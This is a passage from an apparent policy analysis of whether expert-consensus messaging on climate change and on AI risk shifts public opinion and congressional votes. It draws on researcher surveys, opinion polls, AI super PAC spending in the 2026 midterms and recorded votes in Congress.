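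Lobbying probably had a larger effect than any of these on the 2009 bill. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying for or against it, according to *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, from the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago. *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy* (Meng and Rode 2019) matched federal lobbying records with forecasts of how the bill would change the value of each publicly listed company. Companies that expected to lose money lobbied more effectively than those that expected to gain. In a game-theoretic model that used these results to represent firms competing to influence the outcome, lobbying overall reduced the chance of enactment by 13 percentage points. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* gives the change as a fall from 55% to 42%. Meng and Rode put the expected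 cost to society at $60 billion, which implies that the law would have been worth about $460 billion.

The estimate covers one bill and depends on the model, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. On the curve Gilens fitted to past policy proposals, a proposal with 60% support among affluent Americans would need about 24 more points of support to offset a 13-point loss in its chance of adoption. That is far more than any consensus message has produced.

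### Which link failed

The first link held, and the second held partly and improved over time. Americans in the large 2019 experiment guessed on average that 67% of climate scientists agree, which underestimated the consensus by about 30 points. Each additional point of perceived consensus in that experiment came with about 0.08 points more support for action. If that ratio held for a gain this large, correcting everyone's estimate would have raised support by about 2.4 points. Since the gain would have been so small and three-quarters of the public already favored regulation, ignorance of the consensus was not the main obstacle.

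The third link, from believing the experts to wanting action enough to vote on it, was much weaker. Many people told pollsters they supported climate policy, but few made it a priority. Strong support for action grew mostly among Democrats, who became more worried while Republicans didn't.

This one-sidedness then weakened the fourth link. In the House, 52 members crossed party lines in 2009, none did in 2022, and two did in 2025. Part of the change came from Republicans winning many of the rural and Southern seats of Democrats who had opposed the 2009 bill. A Republican who votes against climate policy today may be representing his Republican voters well, even when most of his district disagrees. Better information about climate scientists would give him little reason to change his vote. When an issue divides voters this way, public opinion changes votes in Congress mainly by changing which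 party holds the seat.

Politicians were partly responsible for the failure at the third link, because party cues helped divide voters. Legislators were influencing the public while campaigners were trying to get the public to influence legislators.

### Whether votes would have been worse without the consensus

Defenders of consensus messaging can reply that Congress would have done even less if the public hadn't known that scientists agree. Nobody can observe that alternative, but rough arithmetic shows that it could be true of the closest vote, the House vote on Waxman-Markey in 2009. Suppose Americans had believed that scientists were evenly split, instead of estimating that 67% agreed. If each point of perceived consensus adds 0.08 points of support for action, support would have been about 1.4 points lower. Applying Matsusaka's average slope for state legislators, 1.08, to the House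 gives about six fewer yes votes, and four fewer would have defeated the bill.

Six is probably too high, because sitting members seem to adjust less than comparisons between districts suggest. Also, a bill that passes the House but fails in the Senate does not change emissions. In 2022 and 2025, this kind of persuasion could have changed almost no member's vote.

Evidence from elections strengthens the reply. Anthropocene Magazine's *Climate concerns are driving small but pivotal shifts in voting choices* (2024) reports an analysis by Matthew Burgess and colleagues, who used polling data and an Electoral College simulator. They concluded that voters' concern about climate change may have won Joe Biden the 2020 presidential election. Had he lost, the Inflation Reduction Act would have had neither a vice president to break the Senate tie in its favor nor a president willing to sign it. But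 voters who care about climate change differ from others in many ways, and a statistical model can't adjust for all of them. Even if the finding is right, knowledge of the scientific consensus is only one source of concern about climate change, and the experiments suggest that it is a small one.

This kind of replacement is slow even under severe pressure. *Climate Politics in the United States* (Bombardini, Finan and colleagues, 2025) projects how warming and the growth of green jobs will change elections. It estimates that under worst-case warming, a carbon-pricing bill's chance of passing the House rises by only 9 percentage points between 2020 and 2050. More people vote Democratic in the projection, but both parties move slightly to the right on climate policy, which offsets part of the gain.

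The scientific consensus probably influenced Congress more by informing politicians directly than by changing public opinion. Climate scientists testified to Congress from the 1980s on, the IPCC reported to governments, and Democratic leaders adopted the goal of cutting emissions long before many of their voters ranked it highly. Without the science, there would have been no Waxman-Markey bill. Britain had the same science, and its Parliament passed a binding emissions target in 2008 with only a handful of members opposed, because the leaders of all the main parties supported it. The British case suggests that the effect of expert agreement depended more on how party leaders responded than on whether voters knew what percentage of scientists agreed.

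### How climate change differs from other issues

Climate change should be an easy case for the first two links, because few contested issues have such strong agreement among experts or such a long campaign to publicize that agreement. An issue on which experts are more evenly divided would be a harder case.

Climate change is unusually hard in other respects. Brookings groups the reasons under four headings: complexity, jurisdiction and accountability, collective action and trust, and imagination. The causes and effects of warming are hard to follow, and no single government is responsible for it. One country's cuts do little unless others cut too, which was the objection behind Byrd-Hagel. The worst damage is decades away and hard to picture. In the poll Brookings cites, only 3% of Americans named the environment, pollution or climate change as the top problem.

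The costs of climate policy also fall on particular industries and places. Coal and farm districts therefore had a reason to oppose the 2009 bill whatever their residents thought of climate science, and companies had a reason to spend heavily against it. A proposal whose costs were spread more widely, or whose opponents had less money, would face less resistance.

Economists also broadly agreed on a remedy, which is rarer than expert agreement about a danger. They have favored a carbon price as the cheapest way to cut emissions. Waxman-Markey would have set one, but it failed, and Congress later passed subsidies, which most economists consider less efficient. Voters notice a higher energy bill more readily than they notice efficiency, so the remedy economists preferred was easier to campaign against than subsidies.

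## What experts agree on about AI risk, and what the public already thinks

The climate message had a single figure, 97%, because whether humans are warming the planet is a yes-or-no question. The main question about advanced AI is how likely a disaster is, and specialists' answers range from almost zero to more than half. AI researchers broadly agree that the risks deserve more work than they get, but not that a catastrophe is likely. On most questions that pollsters have put to both groups, the American public is more worried than the researchers are. People would therefore probably learn less from a consensus message on AI than from the climate message.

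### What surveys of AI researchers show

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran one of the largest surveys of AI researchers. They contacted people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied, about 15%. One of several questions about extinction asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 researchers who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers.

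*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents to the same survey, depending on how the question was worded, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

About two-thirds of the researchers thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. They disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, but roughly 70% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey the year before.

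Those answers are three years old, and researchers might give very different numbers today because AI has changed a great deal since. In September 2026 Anthropic said that AI now "leads" more than a quarter of its research and development work (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic*). *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still compared the answers of 241 language models to the extinction question with the researchers' 2023 answers.

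*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. They disagreed about when it would happen and how governments should deal with it, and the academics were more skeptical of explosive progress than the researchers at the leading companies.

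*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what the others said. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks. They judged that, if nothing changes, 18 of the risks each have a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. That is higher than the median of 5%, but the study's examples of a catastrophe were a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, and Hurricane Katrina cost more than that. Experts willing to answer three rounds of questions about AI risk may also worry about it more than their colleagues do.

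The Delphi study comes closest to showing expert agreement on a remedy. Its experts assigned the most responsibility for reducing the risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. That would support a message such as "experts think governments should act", but not one about a specific law.

### What a signature adds

The best-known expert messages on AI are signed statements. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton (*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*,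 which asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

We know how many people signed a statement, but not how many read it and declined. A thousand signatures would be two-thirds of a field of 1,500 specialists but 1% of a field of 100,000. Survey researchers can report a percentage because they know whom they asked, although a low response rate makes that percentage less reliable. If worried AI researchers were more likely to answer the 2023 survey, its figures are too high.

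People who choose to take part can differ greatly from those who don't. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered a slightly modified version of the 2023 extinction question. Their mean answer was 50.5%, against 16.2% among the researchers. Differences in wording and answer format, and the two years between the surveys, may explain some of that gap, but probably not most of it.

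Prominent individuals' estimates are no easier to combine. A note in Klainerman (2026), *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, lists three from autumn 2026. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Averaging these would give a number that none of them endorsed, for an event that they define differently.

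Advocates sometimes treat all of this as one body of agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) asserts a "broad consensus" in the field that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat. Its evidence includes the 2023 statement, estimates by well-known figures, and the 38% of surveyed researchers, a minority, who saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. This evidence shows that many serious people think the threat is significant and that very few researchers would call it zero, but that is weaker than the consensus on climate change.

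The table lists some messages that campaigners might consider.

| Possible message | Basis | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Most AI researchers expect AI to cause human extinction | None | False; the median estimate in 2023 was 5% |
| Half of AI researchers see at least a 5% chance of extinction or something similar | 2023 survey | Accurate for 2023, but half isn't a consensus |
| About 70% of AI researchers want safety research to have a higher priority | 2023 survey | Accurate for 2023, but asks nothing of Congress |
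| Twenty of 25 leading researchers see automated AI research as a severe risk | Field and colleagues | Accurate, but the interviewers chose the 25 |
| Leading AI scientists and company heads call extinction risk a global priority | 2023 statement | Accurate, but doesn't give the share who agree |

The second message could do harm, as figures below 50% did in experiments by Sedona Chinn and colleagues. Opponents could also accurately cite the same survey, since most of its respondents expected AI to turn out well.

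### Experts are less worried than the public

In 2024 the Pew Research Center asked American adults and American AI experts the same questions about AI. The experts were much more optimistic (*Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, 2025).

| | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| More excited than concerned | 11% | 47% |
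| AI is more likely to harm than benefit them personally | 43% | 15% |
| Extremely or very concerned about AI eliminating jobs | 56% | 25% |
| Extremely or very concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |

An honest campaign about how AI experts feel about AI in general would reassure people. Climate campaigners wanted the public to move toward the scientists' view, but moving toward the AI experts' view would reduce concern on most of these questions.

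None of these questions is about catastrophe, which limits the comparison. Someone can look forward to better medical diagnosis and still see a 10% chance of disaster. On regulation, more than half of both experts and the public worried more that the government would do too little than that it would do too much. A campaign could truthfully cite that agreement, although the public already shares the experts' view.

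### Experiments with messages about AI

The closest test of a consensus message on AI concerned its socially beneficial uses rather than its risks. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026), published in *Science Communication*, applied the gateway belief model in two preregistered experiments. Telling people about scientific agreement increased their support for AI that serves social purposes. This suggests that people will take cues from scientists on AI as they do on climate change. It doesn't show that a message about danger would raise support for a law, which is where the climate messages had the least effect. It may also have been easier to persuade people to support something described as socially good.

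Another experiment tested whether people care who delivers the message. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to a control group or to one of four short texts. Each text described AI as either good or bad for the environment and attributed the claim to either a scientist or a journalist. The negative texts lowered people's assessment of AI's environmental impact by 29 points on a scale from −100 to 100 and raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 5.4 points.

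On a 100-point scale, the effect on belief is 14.7 points and the effect on views about regulation is 2.7 points, less than a fifth as large. The effect on regulation is also only just distinguishable from chance. Brodeur and colleagues used a one-sided test, which counts only effects in the predicted direction, and got a p-value of 0.027. The more common two-sided test would give about 0.054, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

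The messenger made a significant difference to only one of the many outcomes, a preference about refrigerators. The negative text raised support for regulation by 7.6 points when it came from a scientist, more than when it came from a journalist, but the difference could easily be chance. Both versions described researchers' findings, so even the journalist's contained expert evidence. The experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether adding "most experts agree" would help.

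In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, researchers compared fearful, hopeful and mixed messages about the existential risk from AI with a control condition. The fearful message raised perceptions of the risk most. All three messages raised support for regulation, and the hopeful one raised it most, partly because it made people more confident that regulation would work. Fear had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development. So the best message may depend on the bill, and a message that only frightens people could leave them doubting that Congress can help.

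Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, go further and argue that campaigns for AI regulation should mostly leave extinction out. They tested messages on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilize them, and existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The paper offers three explanations:

- People avoid reminders of their own death.
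- They underestimate exponential growth, so scenarios of rapid AI progress seem unrealistic.
- They remember and care about dangers that they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

Trippenbach and colleagues add that web searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the 2023 statement. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots.

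The researchers work for organizations that want to mobilize the public, so they had a reason to look for the most effective message, but no obvious reason to favor messages about jobs over messages about extinction. A more serious problem is that people who like a message in a survey may not call a legislator about it. To defend their psychological argument, the researchers also have to explain why *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, had such an impact. They answer that people in 1983 remembered Hiroshima and the bombed cities of the Second World War.

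Trippenbach and colleagues' results are compatible with those of the fear and hope experiment, in which messages about extinction did better than no message. They compared such messages with messages about jobs and found that the extinction messages did no better.

### What Americans thought in autumn 2026

By the autumn of 2026, most Americans thought AI was dangerous and wanted the government to do more about it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults conducted on September 24–28 by AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. In the survey, 64% thought AI technology in the US was developing too quickly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government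 to keep AI under human control, and that 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI. On AI, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party.

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters that ended on October 5, 62% worried that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future, according to a Chinese-language summary, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026). In the same poll, 54% said Congress wasn't taking AI's risks seriously enough. Even more voters, 84%, saw AI as a threat to American workers, which fits the finding that messages about jobs work best.

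Most people express concern when polls ask about extinction. In a September Politico poll reported by Hashim and colleagues, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity", and 17% of both Trump and Harris voters thought it almost certain. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". People can easily agree that something "could potentially" happen, and someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction might reasonably call the risk moderate. Many of these people may therefore agree with the median AI researcher. The 17% who are almost certain clearly don't, and an accurate account of what researchers think would give them reason to worry less.

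Of the same Quinnipiac respondents, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. A law aimed at AI escaping human control would thus address what fewer voters see as the greater danger.

Some polls come from people with a stake in the answer. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a poll commissioned by a new group whose founder, Alex Bores, had run unsuccessfully for Congress in New York as a supporter of AI regulation. Advocates can choose the questions and decide which results to release, so their polls should be trusted less. But advocates of regulation have little reason to understate public concern, and only half of the 1,502 registered voters in this poll said AI was moving too fast, fewer than in the independent polls. AI also came last among 13 issues that voters cared about.

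Poll results can also depend on whether people are offered a "not sure" option. In a May 2026 poll by YouGov (2026), 71% said AI development was moving too fast. Respondents seem to have had no such option, since the three answers add up to 100%. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found 63%, with another 16% not sure. Leaving out those who were not sure raises the Pew figure to 75%, so the two polls probably measured about the same opinion.

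### Before and after the warnings of September 2026

The events of September 2026 were something like a natural experiment on expert warnings. Researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI then called for slower development. If expert warnings change public opinion much, answers to poll questions asked both before and after these events should have shifted.

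The best comparison comes from Quinnipiac, which asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In March 2026, 55% of 1,397 adults said more harm, up from 44% a year earlier, as HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* reports. At the end of September the figure was 53%. If the September sample was about as large, the margin of error on the change is nearly four points. The share may therefore have fallen by as much as about six points or risen by as much as two, and a large rise is very unlikely. The 11-point rise in the year before March came without any comparable burst of warnings.

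But the question is about daily life and the warnings were about extinction, so people could have become more afraid of extinction without changing their answer. In April 2023, 46% of Americans told YouGov that they were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. The signed statement on extinction came out the next month and received worldwide coverage. By late 2024 the figure was 36%, according to MarketingProfs. YouGov (2025) found that it rose again during 2025. Concern clearly doesn't just accumulate as experts issue warnings. The 2023 question came straight after others about AI, which may have inflated the first figure, and other events over those 20 months may also have affected people's answers.

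The parties may have moved apart in September. The table collects questions for which pollsters gave results by party in 2026.

| Poll in 2026 | Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), February–March | AI's effect on the US over ten years will be negative | 45% | 38% | 7 |
| YouGov, May 9–11 | AI is moving too fast | 77% | 68% | 9 |
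| YouGov (2026), May 29–June 1 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), September 18–21 | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Reuters/Ipsos, ended October 5 | Favor stricter government regulation of AI | 80% | 61% | 19 |
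| Reuters/Ipsos, ended October 5 | Favor limits on building data centers | 69% | 43% | 26 |

Only the three questions about pace are similar enough to compare. Democrats gave nearly the same answer to AP-NORC in September as to YouGov in early May, but the Republican figure was 14 points lower in September than in May. Over the same period, the share of all adults who thought AI was moving too slowly rose from 2% to 8%. The obvious explanation is a party cue. In mid-September Trump denounced a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers and said that whoever wins AI wins.

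This is suggestive evidence at best. The two organizations recruit respondents differently, and AP-NORC asked about AI "in the U.S.", which may have made some Republicans think of competition with China. Pollsters would need to repeat one of their own questions to settle whether the gap is real. If it is, it resembles what happened on climate change after 2007, but it opened much faster.

The warnings also coincided with other news. The midterm campaign was under way, data centers had become an issue in several races, and Quinnipiac's release mentions recent alarms about rogue AI agents. These polls can't separate the effect of what experts said from the effects of events or politicians' reactions. They do show that the public was already worried before the month of unusually prominent warnings, so those warnings didn't turn a divided public into a worried one.

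### The ceiling

Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans support making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, and 9% oppose it. A campaign that persuaded everyone else would raise support by only 14 points, and 9 of those would have to come from people who now oppose the requirement.

General questions about regulation have shown similar results for some time. In March, 74% of respondents to a Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) said the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% the year before. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% thought the government had done too little, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans.

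The table roughly estimates how much the ceiling limits gains in support. It applies the effect on support for action from the large American climate experiment, about 0.05 standard deviations, to different starting levels, again assuming a bell curve.

| Support before the message | Example | Support after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | An evenly split public | 52.0% | 2.0 |
| 61% | Republicans on stricter regulation | 62.9% | 1.9 |
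| 80% | Democrats on stricter regulation | 81.4% | 1.4 |
| 86% | All adults on safety standards | 87.1% | 1.1 |

At 86% support, the ceiling cuts the gain from a consensus message almost in half. But the gain would be only two points without the ceiling, so the weakness of the message limits a campaign more than the ceiling does. The ceiling barely affects Republicans, because nearly four in ten of them don't yet favor stricter regulation. A consensus message has the most room to raise support among Republicans, but they also hear the strongest opposing cues.

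Support for a particular law may have much more room to grow than support for regulation in general. A Fox News poll in December 2025 found that eight in ten voters wanted careful development of AI, but they split over who should oversee it: 28% chose the tech industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. In a later poll, 63% lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, according to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*. Expert agreement on who should regulate AI, and how, could therefore change more minds than expert agreement that AI is dangerous. However, governance is one of the subjects on which the 25 researchers disagreed.

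If support is already high, a campaign may do better by making people care more about AI, which still ranks near the bottom of the issues that voters say matter to them. Trippenbach and colleagues also argue this, noting that elites and institutions mostly decide policy when the public isn't paying attention.

The earlier made-up formula, in which each point of support adds between 0.2 and 1 points to the chance of a yes vote depending on salience, shows why this could matter. Suppose a bill has 80% support and a salience of 0.1, and a legislator responds to how far support exceeds 50%. Raising support by 1.4 points adds 0.4 points to the chance of a yes vote. Raising salience to 0.2 instead adds 2.4 points.

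The climate experiments didn't measure salience, so it isn't clear that a consensus message can raise it. A resignation or an open letter from well-known insiders makes a better news story than a survey percentage, so signed statements may attract more attention than surveys, although they are worse evidence of what experts think.

Insiders' warnings also have a credibility problem. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, suggested that the September calls for a slowdown might be an attempt at "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies from competitors. But in a poll cited by Hashim and colleagues, 60% of voters thought AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers. Voters may generally distrust these executives but still believe them when they warn about their own products.

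## AI in the 2026 elections and in votes in Congress

The midterms of November 2026 were the first national elections in which AI was a prominent campaign topic. AI groups spent tens of millions of dollars, voters in more than 30 localities restricted data centers, and Democrats won both houses of Congress. Within a month, Congress passed a law on data centers' energy costs. It doesn't appear to have held a floor vote on any bill about catastrophic risk from advanced AI, the subject of the experts' most prominent warnings.

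### How many voters cared

Very few people chose a candidate mainly because of AI. In an October 2026 New York Times/Siena poll that let voters name any issue as the most important one for their vote, fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centers, while 22% named the economy (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026, *Was this the AI election?*). *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg 2026) cites a survey of more than 6,000 people by Blue Rose Research, David Shor's polling firm. AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, although its importance had risen more than that of any other.

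| Poll in 2026 | Question | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Rose Research, reported in June | Importance of 39 issues | 29th |
| New York Times/Siena, October, national | Most important issue for your vote | Under 0.5%, joint 19th |
| New York Times/Siena, October, battleground states | Most important issue for your vote | Under 1%, above crime, gun policy and racism |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | Most important problem facing the country | 3%, above education |

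Rankings this far down a list are unreliable. In a poll of 1,500 people, a share below 0.5% means at most seven respondents, so one or two different answers could move AI several places. The questions also miss people for whom AI was the third or fourth most important issue.

A tiny share doesn't keep an issue off the floor of Congress, as the House's 2009 vote on the Waxman-Markey climate bill showed.

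Polls disagree about whether either party benefits from AI as an issue. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* shows Democrats with a significant advantage on AI among 1,074 likely voters in mid-September. AP-NORC's poll of all adults a week later found the parties almost tied, with a larger group trusting neither. Likely voters follow politics more closely than other adults, which may explain part of the difference. If the AP-NORC result is more accurate, many people who worry about AI had no obvious reason to switch parties over it.

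Candidates campaigned as if AI mattered more than these polls suggest. Hashim and colleagues report that technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democrats' ad spending, just behind foreign policy and ahead of crime. In almost half of the key battleground races, the Democrats' House campaign committee mentioned AI or data centers in its "redbox", a public web page that tells allied groups what to put in their ads. *A generative election* (Merchant 2026) quotes a Semafor report that Democrats in more than 130 federal and governor's races ran ads against tech companies or data centers.

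Republicans used the issue too. A super PAC backed by President Trump attacked Democrats for their links to data centers, and Florida's attorney general advertised his lawsuit against OpenAI. These ads are evidence of what campaign professionals believed would work, though the professionals can be wrong. The ads may also have made AI more prominent in voters' minds by the time they voted.

### The money

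Most of the AI money came from two networks of super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give to candidates. One of them, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 and supports light regulation and national AI rules that would override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

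Public First, which Anthropic backs, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic also gave millions of dollars to an associated nonprofit, on the condition that none of it be spent on elections.

Leading the Future started with more than $100 million in announced funding but then struggled. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that it received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026 and that Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after a backlash from OpenAI's staff. By mid-October the network had spent $28.4 million and had a little over $20 million left. Together these sums are only about half of the announced funding, and the withdrawn donation explains part of the gap.

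Safety-minded groups were still putting money into the elections. In October, Public First gave another $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, a California legislator who had written AI safety bills, and a new group called Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in spending. Another group, Guardrails Alliance, reported $1.65 million in new donations and had spent $1.2 million against candidates whom Leading the Future supported.

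Stan puts the total for AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, using a tracker run by the writer Molly White. At the end of October, Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, counted just over $29 million from industry-side groups, $18.5 million of it to Republicans and $11 million to Democrats. The two counts may follow different rules, but the difference between them suggests that the safety side spent considerably more, perhaps about $50 million.

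Most of this money went to races that couldn't show whether AI changes votes. The two main networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, and only 5% of their direct spending up to late October went to contested general election races. Groups that support safe candidates can claim high success rates. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, which advertised a success rate of about 92%. Its candidates had won all 74 races in which they were already the favorites, and 10 of the 18 competitive races.

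The most expensive contest over AI was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Safety-minded groups spent $15 million to $19 million supporting him, depending on the source and which groups are included. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote.

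The result is weak evidence of what voters think of AI regulation. Lasher had co-sponsored the same law and supported a moratorium on data centers, so voters who wanted regulation could choose either man. Lasher also had $10 million in support from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, who argues that the attacks helped Bores. Calvin says Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and came within a few thousand votes of winning. But there was also very heavy spending in support of Bores over the same period.

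Leading the Future's largest expenditure on a competitive November race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Most Republicans in close races backed by either AI camp also lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites.

Safety groups did better on election night, but they had mostly sided with the party that was winning. By Rouhandeh's count, AI-skeptic groups had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats. Because Democrats won almost everywhere that year, a group that spent this way would have a good record even if its ads changed no votes.

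The money may still affect Congress by making members fear that it will be spent against them. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that super PACs spend partly to send a signal to other politicians. If an industry can defeat one advocate of regulation, others may keep quiet even if the industry spends nothing against them. That threat is weaker after November, though Leading the Future still has about $20 million.

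### Whether AI helped Democrats win

The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democratic victories at least partly to voters' growing anxiety about AI and technology. Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) also credits anger about data centers with helping Democrats. But Hashim's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concludes that AI doesn't seem to have decided people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

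The case for an effect rests on the campaign ads, the South Carolina result and, above all, the local votes on data centers. Voters decided against data centers on 40 of 41 ballot measures. More than 30 localities across nine states approved moratoriums, bans and other restrictions. Edgewater, Florida, added a ban to its city charter, and Perry, Ohio, set conditions for large data center operators that want tax breaks.

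These places weren't typical, since some of the measures responded directly to a project already under way, and people rarely organize a ballot measure without strong local opposition. But about seven in ten Americans nationally also oppose data center construction in their own area, according to Rouhandeh. The ballot results can't show whether anyone who voted against a data center also switched from a Republican candidate to a Democrat.

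The main evidence against a large effect is polling on how much AI matters to voters. If 0.5% of voters chose a candidate based on AI alone, and 80% of them chose the Democrat instead of splitting evenly, the Democrat's margin would grow by 0.3 percentage points. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% of respondents named AI as the country's biggest problem. They wouldn't necessarily vote on it, but if 3% of voters voted on AI alone and split the same way, the margin would grow by 1.8 points. Effects of this size would change the result only in very close races.

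The scale of the victory also suggests a national cause. The morning after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats, including wins in Kansas and Texas. That House total would be 43 more than a majority requires. The war in Iran had raised gas prices that year, and the Associated Press described the election as a repudiation of Trump and congressional Republicans.

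Brad Carson, who leads Public First, argues that campaigns win by combining small groups of voters who feel strongly about different issues, so an issue can matter without ranking high in a poll. Hashim and colleagues make a similar point about abortion and gun safety, which have never been among most voters' top five issues. AI may also have affected votes through other concerns, such as jobs, corruption and electricity bills. A voter who is angry about her electricity bill and blames a data center will probably tell a pollster that her main issue is the cost of living.

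AI most likely added a little to a Democratic victory that would have happened without it. A better test would compare Democrats' gains in places with disputed data center projects to their gains in similar places without them. It would have to account for developers not choosing sites at random.

### The recorded votes

The Senate voted 99–1 against the moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025. Opponents blocked a data center bill in September 2026, and on December 3 Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (White House, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*, 2026).

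The new law is mainly about construction permits. It sets deadlines of one or two years for federal environmental reviews, which often take five years or more, and generally gives opponents 150 days to challenge an approval in court. Its data center provision makes large computing facilities pay the long-distance power transmission costs that the rules assign to them, according to EconoTimes' *House Sends Senate-Amended Permitting Package to Trump After 249-176 Vote* (2026). The provision covers facilities that train and run AI, provide other software services or mine cryptocurrency. It doesn't limit what AI companies can build or release.

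| Vote | Democrats, yes–no | Republicans, yes–no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, July 1, 2025: remove the moratorium on state AI laws | 47–0 | 52–1 | 99–1 |
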